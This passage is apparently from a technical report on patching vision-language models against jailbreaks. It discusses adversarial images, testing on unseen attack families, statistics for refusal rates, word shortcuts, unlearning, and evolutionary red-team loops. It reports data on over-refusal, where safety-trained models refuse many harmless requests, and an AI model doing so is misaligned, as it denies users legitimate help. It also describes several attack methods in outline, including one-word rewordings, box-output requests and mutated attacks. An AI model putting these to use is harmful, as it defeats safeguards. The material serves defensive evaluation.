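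This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' success on LLaVA with an ordinary encoder, but refusing is probably an easier task. The language model can learn to disregard the image and refuse a harmful typed request based on the text, whereas answering a question about a picture requires details that the perturbation has corrupted. Both of Weng and colleagues' weight-access attacks used typed requests, so their results are weak evidence about requests whose harm is visible only in the picture. For those, the developer probably needs a robust encoder as well.

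### Which deployments face this threat

Anyone can use a model's public weights to compute a perturbation against it. But someone who runs such a model on their own computer can also fine-tune its refusals away, which adversarial training does not prevent. Adversarial training is more useful when the attacker controls the image but not the model. For example, a company might build a customer service tool on an open model, and a user could compute an altered image with the public weights and upload it to the tool.

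An attacker targeting a closed model has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that this is less effective by default than attacking an open model. However, the best method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five current closed models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. That figure seems to count misread images rather than bypassed refusals, so it probably overstates the risk of harmful answers. A developer of a closed model can reasonably patch the ordinary attack families first, then use perturbations computed on open models to find out whether adversarial training is worthwhile.

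## Testing the patch on attacks it was not trained on

Fine-tuning a model on a batch of red-team inputs usually stops those inputs from working. To find out whether the patch also stops other attacks, the developer has to test the model on inputs that differ from the training data and have someone attack the patched model.

### Five tests and the claims they support

For the photographed note about forging a medical certificate, the tests could look like this:

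| Test | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained inputs | The same photograph, uploaded several times | The training worked on these inputs |
| New items from the same family | Other handwritten notes with other harmful requests | The patch covers harmful requests in handwriting |
| Unseen family | A harmful request drawn as a flowchart, with no flowcharts in training | The patch carries over to at least one other attack idea |
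| Unseen output format | A request to mark where the forged signature should go, with no such requests in training | The refusals don't depend on answering in words |
| Adaptive attacker | A tester who queries the patched model and revises the attack after each refusal | The patch held against this tester, with this access and this much time |

The tests can be ranked roughly from easiest to hardest to pass, but a model that passes a hard test can still fail an easier one. An attacker who asks only for written answers won't discover that the model complies when asked to draw a box.

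Even the inputs used to train the patch need to be rerun on the unpatched model for comparison. Testers keep the inputs that worked, and some of those worked partly by luck. If each of 100 collected inputs has a 50% chance of working on any one try, about 50 will fail on a rerun without the patch. A developer who reruns them only on the patched model would credit the patch with those 50 failures.

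### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tester tries 20 new photographed notes and the patched model refuses them all. If attacks of this kind succeed with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

A true success rate of about 14% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Only at higher rates would 20 refusals in a row happen less than 5% of the time. The limit falls slowly as the test grows:

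| Attempts, all refused | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Above about 30 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation. (Statistical software often gives 16.8% for 20 attempts, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.)

The usual formula for error bars fails here. It gives the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of attempts, so with no successes the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula understates uncertainty on small tests generally. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

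The 95% Wilson score interval for a proportion p̂ observed in n trials is ( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, have the same weakness, since resampling 20 refusals always gives 20 refusals. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% of the time with 100. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at both sizes.

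In the earlier example, one successful attack in 20 on the random split gives a Wilson interval of 1% to 24%, and 15 in 25 on the held-out family of distorted photographs gives 41% to 77%. Both estimates are very imprecise, but the intervals don't overlap, so the developer can be fairly confident that the patch works worse on the held-out family.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Twenty photographs of one note in different handwriting are closer to a single trial than to 20, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests with related questions, intervals were unreliable even after a standard correction for the relatedness. The limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test, so even a thousand refused notes are no evidence that the model will refuse flowcharts.

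### Comparing the model before and after

A fair comparison allows the same number of tries against both versions of the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The two figures measure different things because the 89% effectively counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% came from a single response per request.

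They also sent plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. (Many of the requests, which came from an earlier study, were not very harmful in the first place.)

Suppose a patch reduces the chance of success on each try from 20% to 2%. The attack success rate then falls from 20% to 2% with one try per request, and from almost 100% to 64% with 50 independent tries. Both comparisons are fair, and a developer should probably report both, since a casual user may try once and a determined one many times. Comparing 50 tries before the patch with one try after it would make the patch look far better than it is.

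Chen and colleagues set the temperature of the models they attacked to zero, so each model nearly always gave its most likely response. A developer whose product samples more randomly should test the model with the product's sampling settings, because a rare harmful response may never appear at temperature zero.

The judge can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then on average

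measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

A patch changes how the model writes, so it can change both of the judge's error rates. Suppose one patch reduces the true rate of harmful responses to 10% using long refusals that describe the danger, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses but also 15% of these refusals. The measured rate is 22.5%. Another patch leaves the true rate at 30% but teaches the model to put a warning before its harmful answers. If the judge flags only 40% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones, the measured rate is 15.5%, so the second patch appears safer even though its true rate is three times as high.

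Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. A developer can have people label a sample of responses from the patched and unpatched models, estimate both error rates for each, and solve the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Running the same inputs on the model before and after the patch makes a small test more informative. Suppose 12 of 20 inputs work as attacks before the patch and 6 work after. If the patch stopped six that had worked and let through none that had failed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it stopped eight and let through two, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

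### Fine-tuning on ARMS-Bench

Chen and colleagues tested patches against three attackers. They fine-tuned one copy of InternVL3-38B on ordinary examples only. They trained two other copies on 4,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from JailbreakV, an existing set of attacks, for one copy and from ARMS-Bench for the other.

They then attacked each copy with ARMS, X-Teaming and SI-Attack. The table shows attack success rates (lower is better) on StrongReject and on requests that break the EU AI Act.

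| Fine-tuning data | ARMS, StrongReject | X-Teaming, StrongReject | SI-Attack, StrongReject | ARMS, EU AI Act | X-Teaming, EU AI Act | SI-Attack, EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 82.7% | 67.7% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary only | 95.0% | 80.8% | 66.5% | 89.2% | 53.8% | 70.8% |
| With JailbreakV | 98.0% | 86.5% | 20.6% | 87.7% | 56.9% | 16.9% |
| With ARMS-Bench | 69.6% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

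The JailbreakV patch shows why testing with one attack isn't enough. It cut SI-Attack's success rate by more than two thirds, but ARMS and X-Teaming worked about as well as before.

The ARMS-Bench patch did much better, but none of the three attackers was entirely new to it. ARMS had produced the training data using strategies that included SI-Attack's shuffling, so SI-Attack's 0.0% is closer to a result on new examples of a familiar type of attack. X-Teaming comes closest to an unseen type, but it attacks over several turns, and the ARMS library also has strategies that escalate gradually or divide a request among fictional characters. Multi-turn conversations make up about 7% of ARMS-Bench.

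The most worrying number is the 69.6%. ARMS used the same library of strategies to collect the training data and to test the patched model, and it still got harmful responses much of the time. An attacker using strategies from outside the library might succeed even more often.

The StrongReject figures are mean harm scores, not the share of requests that worked. For example, when ARMS attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the mean was 95.2%, but only 78.3% of the responses got the top score. The patched model's drop from 98.5% to 69.6% could mean that it firmly refuses about 30% of the requests, or that it answers most of them less harmfully.

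The EU AI Act figures are shares of 65 cases, so the fall from 87.7% to 29.2% corresponds to a drop from 57 cases to 19. The Wilson interval for the lower figure is 20% to 41%. Only responses with the top score of 5 count, so some of the improvement may come from responses that fell to 4. ARMS-Bench contains examples of EU AI Act violations, so the patch's training data included similar kinds of harm.

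ARMS probably adapted its attacks to the patched model rather than only replaying attacks that had worked on the original. Chen and colleagues never state this outright, but they write that they followed their earlier experiments, in which ARMS revised its attacks in response to each model. If they only replayed old attacks, the 69.6% would understate what an adaptive attacker could do.

The comparison with JailbreakV also doesn't isolate the value of better attacks. The JailbreakV examples had standard refusals as targets, while the ARMS-Bench examples had refusals that explained the policy violation, along with the kind of augmentation that Qi and colleagues designed against shallow refusals. Each of these differences could explain part of the gain. Using the same style of response for both sets would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the responses.

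Chen and colleagues conclude that the patch preserved general ability, but their results show a modest loss. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 64.5% on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, and from 71.0% to 71.7% on MathVista, a visual maths test. However, it fell from 44.0% to 40.5% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. A copy trained only on the ordinary examples scored 42.9%, so those examples may explain about a third of that drop. The patched model also scored slightly below that copy on the other two tests. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests.

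### Asking for a box instead of an answer

A request can also be new to the patch because it calls for a kind of answer the patch was not trained on. Shayegani and colleagues found that models refuse less often when asked to draw a point or box than when asked to answer in words. This gap exists even in models with strong refusals. On harmful requests from a robot-safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% when asked to answer in words and 39.6% when asked to point. A robot that acts on the point could hurt someone even though the model wrote nothing harmful.

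The table gives fuller results for Qwen3-VL-8B after training on safety examples that called for written answers, boxes or both (the full mixture). The first five rows show how often the model refused harmful requests, where higher is better. The last row shows how often it refused harmless requests on MOSSBench, where lower is better.

| Test | Before | Written answers only | Boxes only | Full mixture |
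|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, box | 9.7% | 1.8% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Social bias, box | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Robot safety, box | 4.9% | 3.0% | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| Direct harm, words | 78.0% | 86.5% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Robot safety, words | 45.7% | 63.4% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| Harmless requests | 15.3% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 24.7% |

Only the "written answers only" column tests the patch on an unseen output format, and there the patch failed, with the model refusing even fewer box requests than before. A developer who checked only written answers would have seen refusals rise and missed this drop. The full mixture's 96.5% comes from a model trained to refuse such requests on a different part of the same dataset, so it is evidence only about new requests of a familiar kind.

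The robot-safety test is harder because the training data had no examples from that domain. The full mixture raised refusals of box requests from 4.9% to 68.9%, which is impressive for 120 refusals. But the refusal rate varied widely by target. The model refused 97.2% of requests that would harm a person, 64.0% of those that would damage property, and 59.0% of those that would damage the robot.

Transfer also depends on the training mixture in ways that are hard to predict, and broader safety data doesn't necessarily transfer better to a particular new domain. When the researchers removed the social-bias examples, the refusal rate on robot-safety box requests rose to 82.9%, although refusals in the social-bias test fell from 92.8% to 73.4%. When they kept the social-bias examples but removed the direct-harm ones, the refusal rate on the robot-safety requests was only 25.6%.

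Training on mixtures that left out either the benign safety examples or all coordinates produced models that refused nearly all harmful box requests but were useless in practice. Without the benign examples, the model also refused 91.3% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. Without coordinates, it largely lost the ability to locate objects, and the judge counted its empty answers as refusals. Because a high refusal rate may come from a broken model, testers should always run harmless requests in the same output format as well.

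A written refusal can also cause problems for a program that requires coordinates. Shayegani and colleagues therefore tried a placeholder refusal, which puts the written refusal in the output's label and returns the corner box [0, 0, 1, 1]. The program can read this output, but its developer still has to make it check for the placeholder, or it might click in the corner of the screen.

The two styles were also compared on VisionReasoner-7B, using identical training inputs. The plain-refusal version refused 85.4% of robot-safety box requests, compared with 72.6% for the placeholder version. The placeholder version refused fewer harmless requests in MOSSBench, at 9.0% compared with 13.0%. The placeholder version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89.6% of robot-safety requests, but it had trained on 300 refusals instead of 120. Without the full set of coordinate examples, placeholders also preserved more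 of Qwen3-VL-8B's ability to point at objects, with 52.5% accuracy compared with 6.7% for plain refusals, but the placeholder version still refused nearly every harmless box request.

Telling the model that it could return a placeholder did not solve the problem. With this instruction in its system prompt, the unpatched Qwen3-VL-8B refused 39.5% of direct-harm box requests, up from 9.7%. In the social-bias test, refusals fell from 15.0% to 11.8%. The instruction also made the model refuse, in words, 43.7% of the harmless controls in the direct-harm test, up from none. The lack of a suitable way to refuse probably explains only a small part of the problem.

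A tester also has to grade the output that a program will use, because the model's reasoning can contradict it. On social-bias requests, the unpatched VisionReasoner-7B wrote reasoning in favor of refusing 64.5% of the time, yet it returned a location in over 99% of cases. A judge that read only the reasoning would have labeled most of those cases safe. These harmful requests didn't include jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the patched models would resist someone trying to get around their refusals.

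### Letting the attacker adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them.

Three of those defences trained a model on known attacks, much as a safety patch does. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, which rose to 96% when the attacker could adapt. The defences were for language models and mostly concerned text, but there is no obvious reason to expect patches for images to do better, since an attacker who can also change the picture has more options.

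Testers should have the same access that real attackers will have, including the weights if the developer plans to release them. Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling human testers how the defence works. For a patch, this could include which attack families were in the training data, so that testers spend their time on other kinds of attack.

A patch is worth testing with human attackers as well as automated ones. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result pools many people's attempts, so a typical tester might not do better than the search. But a failed automated search is still only weak evidence that nobody else will succeed.

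The developer should report how attack success grows with the number of queries. A patch that forces an attacker to make 200 queries instead of two may be useful in a product that suspends suspicious accounts, but it helps much less with an open model that anyone can query in private.

Each attempt in an adaptive search depends on the ones before it, so confidence limits should not treat attempts as independent trials. Suppose an attacker tries 20 harmful requests, makes 30 attempts at each and never succeeds. The sample contains only 20 requests, so the upper limit on this attacker's success rate with 30 attempts per request is about 14%. Treating the attempts as 600 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.5%.

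## Learned shortcuts and refusals of harmless requests

A patched model can refuse every harmful request in a test without learning to recognise harm. If the harmful requests in its training data share an irrelevant feature that the harmless ones lack, the model can learn to refuse requests with that feature instead. It will then answer harmful requests that lack the feature and refuse harmless ones that have it.

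### How a shortcut passes the test

Suppose testers save all their adversarial inputs as screenshots with dark backgrounds, while the benign data comes from a photo library and has white backgrounds. The model then sees only two of the four possible combinations in training:

| | Dark background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | In training, with a refusal | Not in training |
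| Harmless request | Not in training | In training, with an answer |

The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse images with dark backgrounds" fit this data equally well. A random held-out split contains the same two combinations, so a model that had learned only the background rule would get a perfect score.

Researchers call this kind of link between an irrelevant feature and the correct response a spurious correlation. Even an imperfect correlation can matter. If a word appears in 80% of the requests the model should answer and 5% of those it should refuse, and the two groups are the same size, the odds are 16 to 1 that the model should answer a request containing the word. The model can also detect a word much more easily than it can detect harm.

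### One changed word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025; not the team that built ARMS) tests for such a shortcut in models trained on VLGuard. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5-7B's training had reduced the attack success rate on VLGuard's harmful test requests from 64.25% to 0.23%. The researchers then reworded each request by changing one inessential word. With one rewording per request, attacks succeeded 24.66% of the time (29% in the paper's text). With three rewordings, an attack counted as successful if any of them worked, and the rate was 54.98%. With more, it approached 90%.

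A similar change to harmless requests had the opposite effect. A single rewording raised the patched model's refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%, while the unpatched model's rate stayed at 0.36%.

The jump from 0.23% to 54.98% somewhat exaggerates the damage because it compares one attempt with three. The rewordings worked better on the unpatched model, where the success rate was 74.43% with one attempt and 90.27% with three, so the patch still stopped many attacks. But extra attempts alone don't explain its failures, since paraphrases without the critical word remained ineffective however many the researchers tried.

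The judge may also have inflated the success rates. It checked whether a response was detailed and relevant to the request, and the researchers counted every relevant response as unsafe. A long, specific warning could therefore count as a successful attack.

The problem appeared in more than one model and with more than one training method. The three-attempt rate was 57.01% for a patched model with 13 billion parameters and 69.23% for a LoRA version of the smaller model. Adding noise or blur to the images, or changing their colours, made almost no difference, which suggests that the shortcut depends on the text.

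### Tracing the shortcut to the training data

Chen and colleagues counted words in VLGuard's training requests. One ordinary word, unrelated to harm, appeared in more than 80% of the harmless requests, which are paired with helpful answers. Another word, also unrelated to harm, appeared only in harmful requests, which are paired with refusals.

They then replaced individual words in test requests with a blank token and measured how the probability of a refusal changed. Blanking out the word associated with answers made the patched model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, and blanking out the word associated with refusals made it less likely to refuse harmless ones.

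Together, the counts and the masking test are good evidence that the patched model relies on these words because of VLGuard. A stronger test would be to balance the words in VLGuard, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappears. Chen and colleagues don't report doing this.

Their explanation is less convincing for a model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning. A word that was rare in the training data raised attack success in one attempt from about 12% to nearly 30%. A very common word raised refusals of harmless requests from about 39% to 79%, even though SPA-VL contains both good and bad responses to requests with that word. The model is sensitive to irrelevant wording, but simple word counts wouldn't have predicted each word's effect.

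Work on text models supports the general idea. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and studied the harmless wording that remained. Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to this wording in the models' internal activations than harmless requests they answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation in which each training update that makes a model more likely to refuse one request also affects how it responds to others, with a larger effect on requests it processes similarly. After safety training, the models in that study refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

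The wording of the refusal can also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated training responses into the refusal statement and the reason for it, and found that the statement itself was a significant cause of false refusals in text models. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that formatting can also become a shortcut, but it did not test models that take images.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

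Chen and colleagues propose replacing the refusal examples with machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. Their objective is

L(θ) = ℓ_u(θ) + γ · ℓ_r(θ),

where ℓ_u removes the model's ability to respond usefully to harmful requests, ℓ_r preserves its ordinary abilities, and γ sets the balance. The training contains no refusals, so the model can't learn to associate a word with a refusal from it.

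They tried two versions of ℓ_u. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on harmful material by minimising the average of

‖M_θ(x) − c · v‖².

Here x is a harmful request joined to a harmful answer, M_θ(x) is the model's activations for x in three of its layers, v is a random vector and c is a constant. As the activations move towards the random vector, they carry less of the information that the later layers need to produce a useful answer. For harmless inputs, ℓ_r combines the usual training loss with a penalty for activations that differ from the original model's.

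The other version, negative preference optimisation (NPO), works like DPO with only a rejected example. It minimises the average of

−(2/β) · log σ( −β · log( p_θ(x) / p_ref(x) ) ),

where x is a harmful request and p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the original model. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and with β = 0.6, as in the experiments, the loss is 2.31. If training reduces p_θ(x) to a hundredth of its original value, the loss falls to 0.20. After that there is little left to gain, which limits how far training pushes the model.

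These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test requests, where lower is better in every column:

| Training | Attack success, original requests | Attack success, three rewordings | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| VLGuard, mixed into original training | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
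| VLGuard, finished model patched | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

Unlearning was slightly worse on the original requests and far better on the reworded ones. It reduced general ability only a little. RMU lowered accuracy by less than two points on each of four sets of questions about images.

Instead of complying with the original harmful requests, the model trained with RMU gave irrelevant responses 93.96% of the time and refused only 4.75% of the time. The judge's "irrelevant" label also covers vague, badly written and nonsensical answers. NPO led to more refusals (51.09%), but 46.42% of responses were still irrelevant. An honest user who asked a borderline question and got an irrelevant answer would have no explanation and might think the product was broken.

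Irrelevant answers also make the low refusal rates on harmless requests hard to interpret. RMU's training data still has different wording in its harmful and harmless halves, so the model could learn to give useless answers whenever it sees a certain word, and those wouldn't count as refusals. The general accuracy tests suggest this doesn't happen with ordinary questions, but they don't cover the reworded requests. A developer who tries unlearning should check whether the model's answers to harmless requests are useful, as well as how often it refuses them. Training the model to refuse after unlearning might restore clear explanations, but could also bring back the shortcut.

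### Matched pairs

A more direct remedy is to pair each harmful training example with a harmless one that differs only in the harmful element. For example, *ContraSafe-VL* contains 10,115 pairs with the same text, different images and opposite safety labels. A question about planning an event might appear once with a picture of a riot and once with a picture of a street fair.

To see why this helps, treat each response as either a refusal or an answer. A model that ignores the image must assign the same refusal probability p to both halves of the pair, so its total loss is

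−log p − log(1 − p).

The lowest loss the model can reach from the text alone is 1.39, at p = 0.5, because the text is identical in both halves. To bring the loss close to zero, the model has to use the image.

*ContraSafe-VL* adds a preference loss that compares images instead of responses. For a request q and a response y that suits image m but not its counterpart m′, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q) ] ),

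where r is the log of the response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the frozen reference copy. If y is a refusal and m makes the request harmful, training makes the refusal more likely with m than with m′. If y is a helpful answer, m is the harmless image. The full objective adds this to the ordinary DPO loss.

Pairs can also introduce shortcuts. If every harmful image came from an image editor, the model could learn to refuse edited images. *ContraSafe-VL* therefore edits some harmful scenes to make them safe and some safe scenes to make them harmful. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs for testing. In one version of its data, it copies pixels so that the two images in a pair are identical outside the edited region. It also includes 57 pairs that use the same image with requests that differ in exactly one word. Pairs like these could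 help remove visual shortcuts, such as the dark backgrounds in the invented example.

Training Qwen2-VL-7B on the full *ContraSafe-VL* data, including its pairs, raised the model's average share of safe responses on eight safety tests from 71.5% to 96.9%, and the model refused 6.3% of harmless requests. Training on MM-RLHF, an existing preference dataset, gave 95.5% on the safety tests. The full *ContraSafe-VL* data also gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than a version without the pairs. A version that kept the pairs but replaced one image in each with a random crop of the other also did worse, so the benefit seems to depend on meaningful changes to the picture and not just on extra training.

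One of the models that voted on the training labels also graded the safety of the test responses, and another of them detected the refusals, so some of the improvement may come from learning to agree with those models. The main tests also don't include the one-word changes from *Safety Mirage*, which would show more directly whether the pairs had removed the text shortcut.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) provides over 1,500 manually checked pairs of harmful and harmless images. Vision-language models struggled to tell the two apart, and training on the pairs helped small guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, learn from fewer examples. For a patch, a developer can make a harmless version of each input that testers have found, keeping the same layout, style and source.

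### Measuring over-refusal

Ordinary requests aren't a demanding test of over-refusal, because even an overcautious model may answer most of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, collected 300 harmless requests with images that models are likely to misjudge. There are 100 of each of these types:

- Exaggerated risk, where something looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit.
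- Negated harm, where the picture opposes the harm it shows, such as a poster against domestic violence.
- Counterintuitive interpretation, where only an unlikely reading is harmful. In one example, a girl is holding a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

Language models helped draft the scenarios. The researchers removed any that seemed harmful or unnatural, then asked five outside reviewers about each remaining request. For 9% of the requests, a majority said an AI could not answer without providing harmful content, so a perfect model might reasonably refuse a few.

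A response counts as compliance if it makes any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. Offering general advice or alternatives without answering counts as a refusal. Human raters agreed on 97.8% of the responses, but automatic grading was less reliable. Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal rate was 55.0% when graded by GPT-4V, compared with 65.3% when graded by humans. For mPLUG-Owl2, an open model, the rates were 10.0% and 0.7%. Errors of this size could hide a substantial rise in refusals or make one appear when there was none.

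The test is also fairly small. If a model refuses 63 of the 300 requests, its refusal rate is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 26%, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Li and colleagues also made a harmful version of the test by adding explicit malice to the scenarios. Across the 20 models they tested, those that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones as well. This wasn't inevitable, since human evaluators judged that GPT-4V refused only 2% of the harmless set. Refusal rates for the same model could also differ greatly between products. Claude 3 Opus refused 30.7% through its API and 76.3% on its website, perhaps because the website had extra filters. Testing only the model can therefore miss refusals that users encounter.

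The right fix for a refusal depends on its cause. When researchers examined 30 refused requests more closely, accurate descriptions of the images often resolved refusals in which the model had exaggerated a risk. For the other two types, the models usually still refused even when given both a description and the user's intention. Better image recognition would probably help with the model dinosaur, but the poster and parrot cases require better training on when to refuse.

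### Large increases in reasoning models

Two groups used MOSSBench to test what safety training does to vision-language models that reason before answering. Rong and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. Both compared VLGuard with Think-in-Safety, a dataset whose targets include safety reasoning written by a stronger model. The last column gives the result of each group's own method. All figures are refusals of harmless requests:

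| Model | Before | VLGuard | Think-in-Safety | Group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 27.0% | 98.3% | 68.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 21.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 16.3% | 86.7% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| R1-OneVision | 3.3% | 76.8% | 56.0% | 48.3% |

VLGuard had also badly damaged the Qwen models' general abilities, which might partly explain their refusal rates. Yousaf and colleagues' results make this a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. After VLGuard training, LLaVA-CoT's average on five general tests fell only from 61.5% to 60.3%, and R1-OneVision's rose from 63.1% to 66.0%. As in Zong and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, these averages did not reflect the rise in refusals.

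Safety training can avoid increases this large. With carefully chosen benign data, Shayegani and colleagues limited the rise on MOSSBench to about nine points for a different version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

The method from Rong and colleagues, SafeGRPO, uses reinforcement learning. The model first labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then responds. Its reward is

R = F · (0.5 · T + 0.5 · B).

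F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. T scores the labels, and is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. B is 1 only if that label is right and the model then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. The reward directly penalises over-refusal, because a model that labels a harmless request correctly but refuses it anyway gets at most 0.5, and one that wrongly labels the combination unsafe gets nothing.

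SafeGRPO's training inputs came mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, with new labels. Its low refusal rates suggest that the training signal matters as well as the choice of inputs, although the new labels and filtering may also have helped.

Yousaf and colleagues kept supervised fine-tuning but had each model write its own safety targets, with separate guidance for the reasoning and the final answer. They argue that targets written by another model also pass on that model's threshold for refusing. Using the same inputs as Think-in-Safety, their method lowered refusals on MOSSBench by seven or eight points, but both models still refused about half of the harmless requests.

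### What a ten-point rise costs

Suppose a product receives a million requests with images each day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 are harmless but look sensitive, like those in MOSSBench. If a patch raised refusals of the sensitive-looking requests by ten percentage points, the product would refuse 2,000 more harmless requests a day, twice the number of harmful requests it receives. A rise of 74 points, as in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking after VLGuard training, would add 14,800 refusals a day.

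Suppose the same patch reduces the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 30% to 5%. It then prevents 250 harmful answers a day and causes eight wrong refusals for each one prevented. This may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous, but not if most are only mildly inappropriate. If refusals rose by ten percentage points across all 999,000 harmless requests, there would be about 400 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

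The result depends heavily on the share of harmless requests that look sensitive, which MOSSBench can't measure. A developer can estimate this share by having people label a random sample of real traffic, where privacy rules allow it. It could be much higher in a product for nurses or museum staff than in one that reads receipts.

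## Repeating the cycle without losing earlier fixes

A patch changes which attacks work, so attacks collected before it are a poor guide to the remaining weaknesses. ARMS, for example, still often broke the model Chen and colleagues had patched with ARMS-Bench. The developer therefore has to run the search again on the patched model, train on the new attacks it finds, and check that this training hasn't undone the earlier fixes.

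In the invented case of the forged medical certificate, suppose the first patch makes the model refuse requests that come as photographed notes. A second search then shows that the model still explains the forgery when the request comes as a flowchart. If the developer now trains only on flowcharts, the training data contains no examples of refusing photographed notes, and the first weakness may return.

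### The loop in outline

```
model   = current model
archive = empty    (attacks for training, from every round)
tests   = harmless requests, plus attacks kept out of training

repeat:
    found = attacks that work on model, after a fixed amount of searching
    if found has fewer than k attacks: stop
    put some of found into tests
    write safe responses for the rest and add them to archive
    candidate = model fine-tuned on archive + benign data
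    if candidate passes tests: model = candidate
    else: change the mixture and retrain, or keep model and stop
```

The archive is cumulative, so the third round trains on attacks from all three rounds, and the training set grows each time. If each round adds 200 attacks and the developer keeps attacks at 5% of the mixture, the first round needs 3,800 benign examples and the tenth needs 38,000. The developer can instead train on a sample of the archive, but the model may lose the fixes for attacks that the sample leaves out.

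The stopping rule requires the same amount of searching each round, because a shorter search finds fewer attacks even if the model hasn't improved. An attacker stuck on one approach will also find few, so it's worth trying a different attacker before stopping. The loop in *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead stops when no candidate passes its tests of safety and helpfulness. Stopping this way may leave known weaknesses unfixed.

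### How CEMMA evolves its attacks

Shi and colleagues built CEMMA, a loop of this kind for vision-language models. Its attacker changes only the text of each input, because changing the image too would make the search much larger and could change what the request means.

The attacker starts with a population of inputs from three known attack families: FigStep, mirrored images, and pictures related to the harmful request. In each generation, it tries every input on the current model, and a judge scores each response from 1 to 5, or −1 if it is off topic. Successful inputs go into the archive, and the highest-scoring ones become parents of the next generation.

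A language model, Qwen3-Max, writes the new inputs in three ways:

- Mutation rewords a successful attack without changing its purpose.
- Crossover takes the framing of a successful attack and applies it to one that failed, keeping the failed attack's image and request.
- Differential evolution compares a success with a failure and applies the difference in style to another attack.

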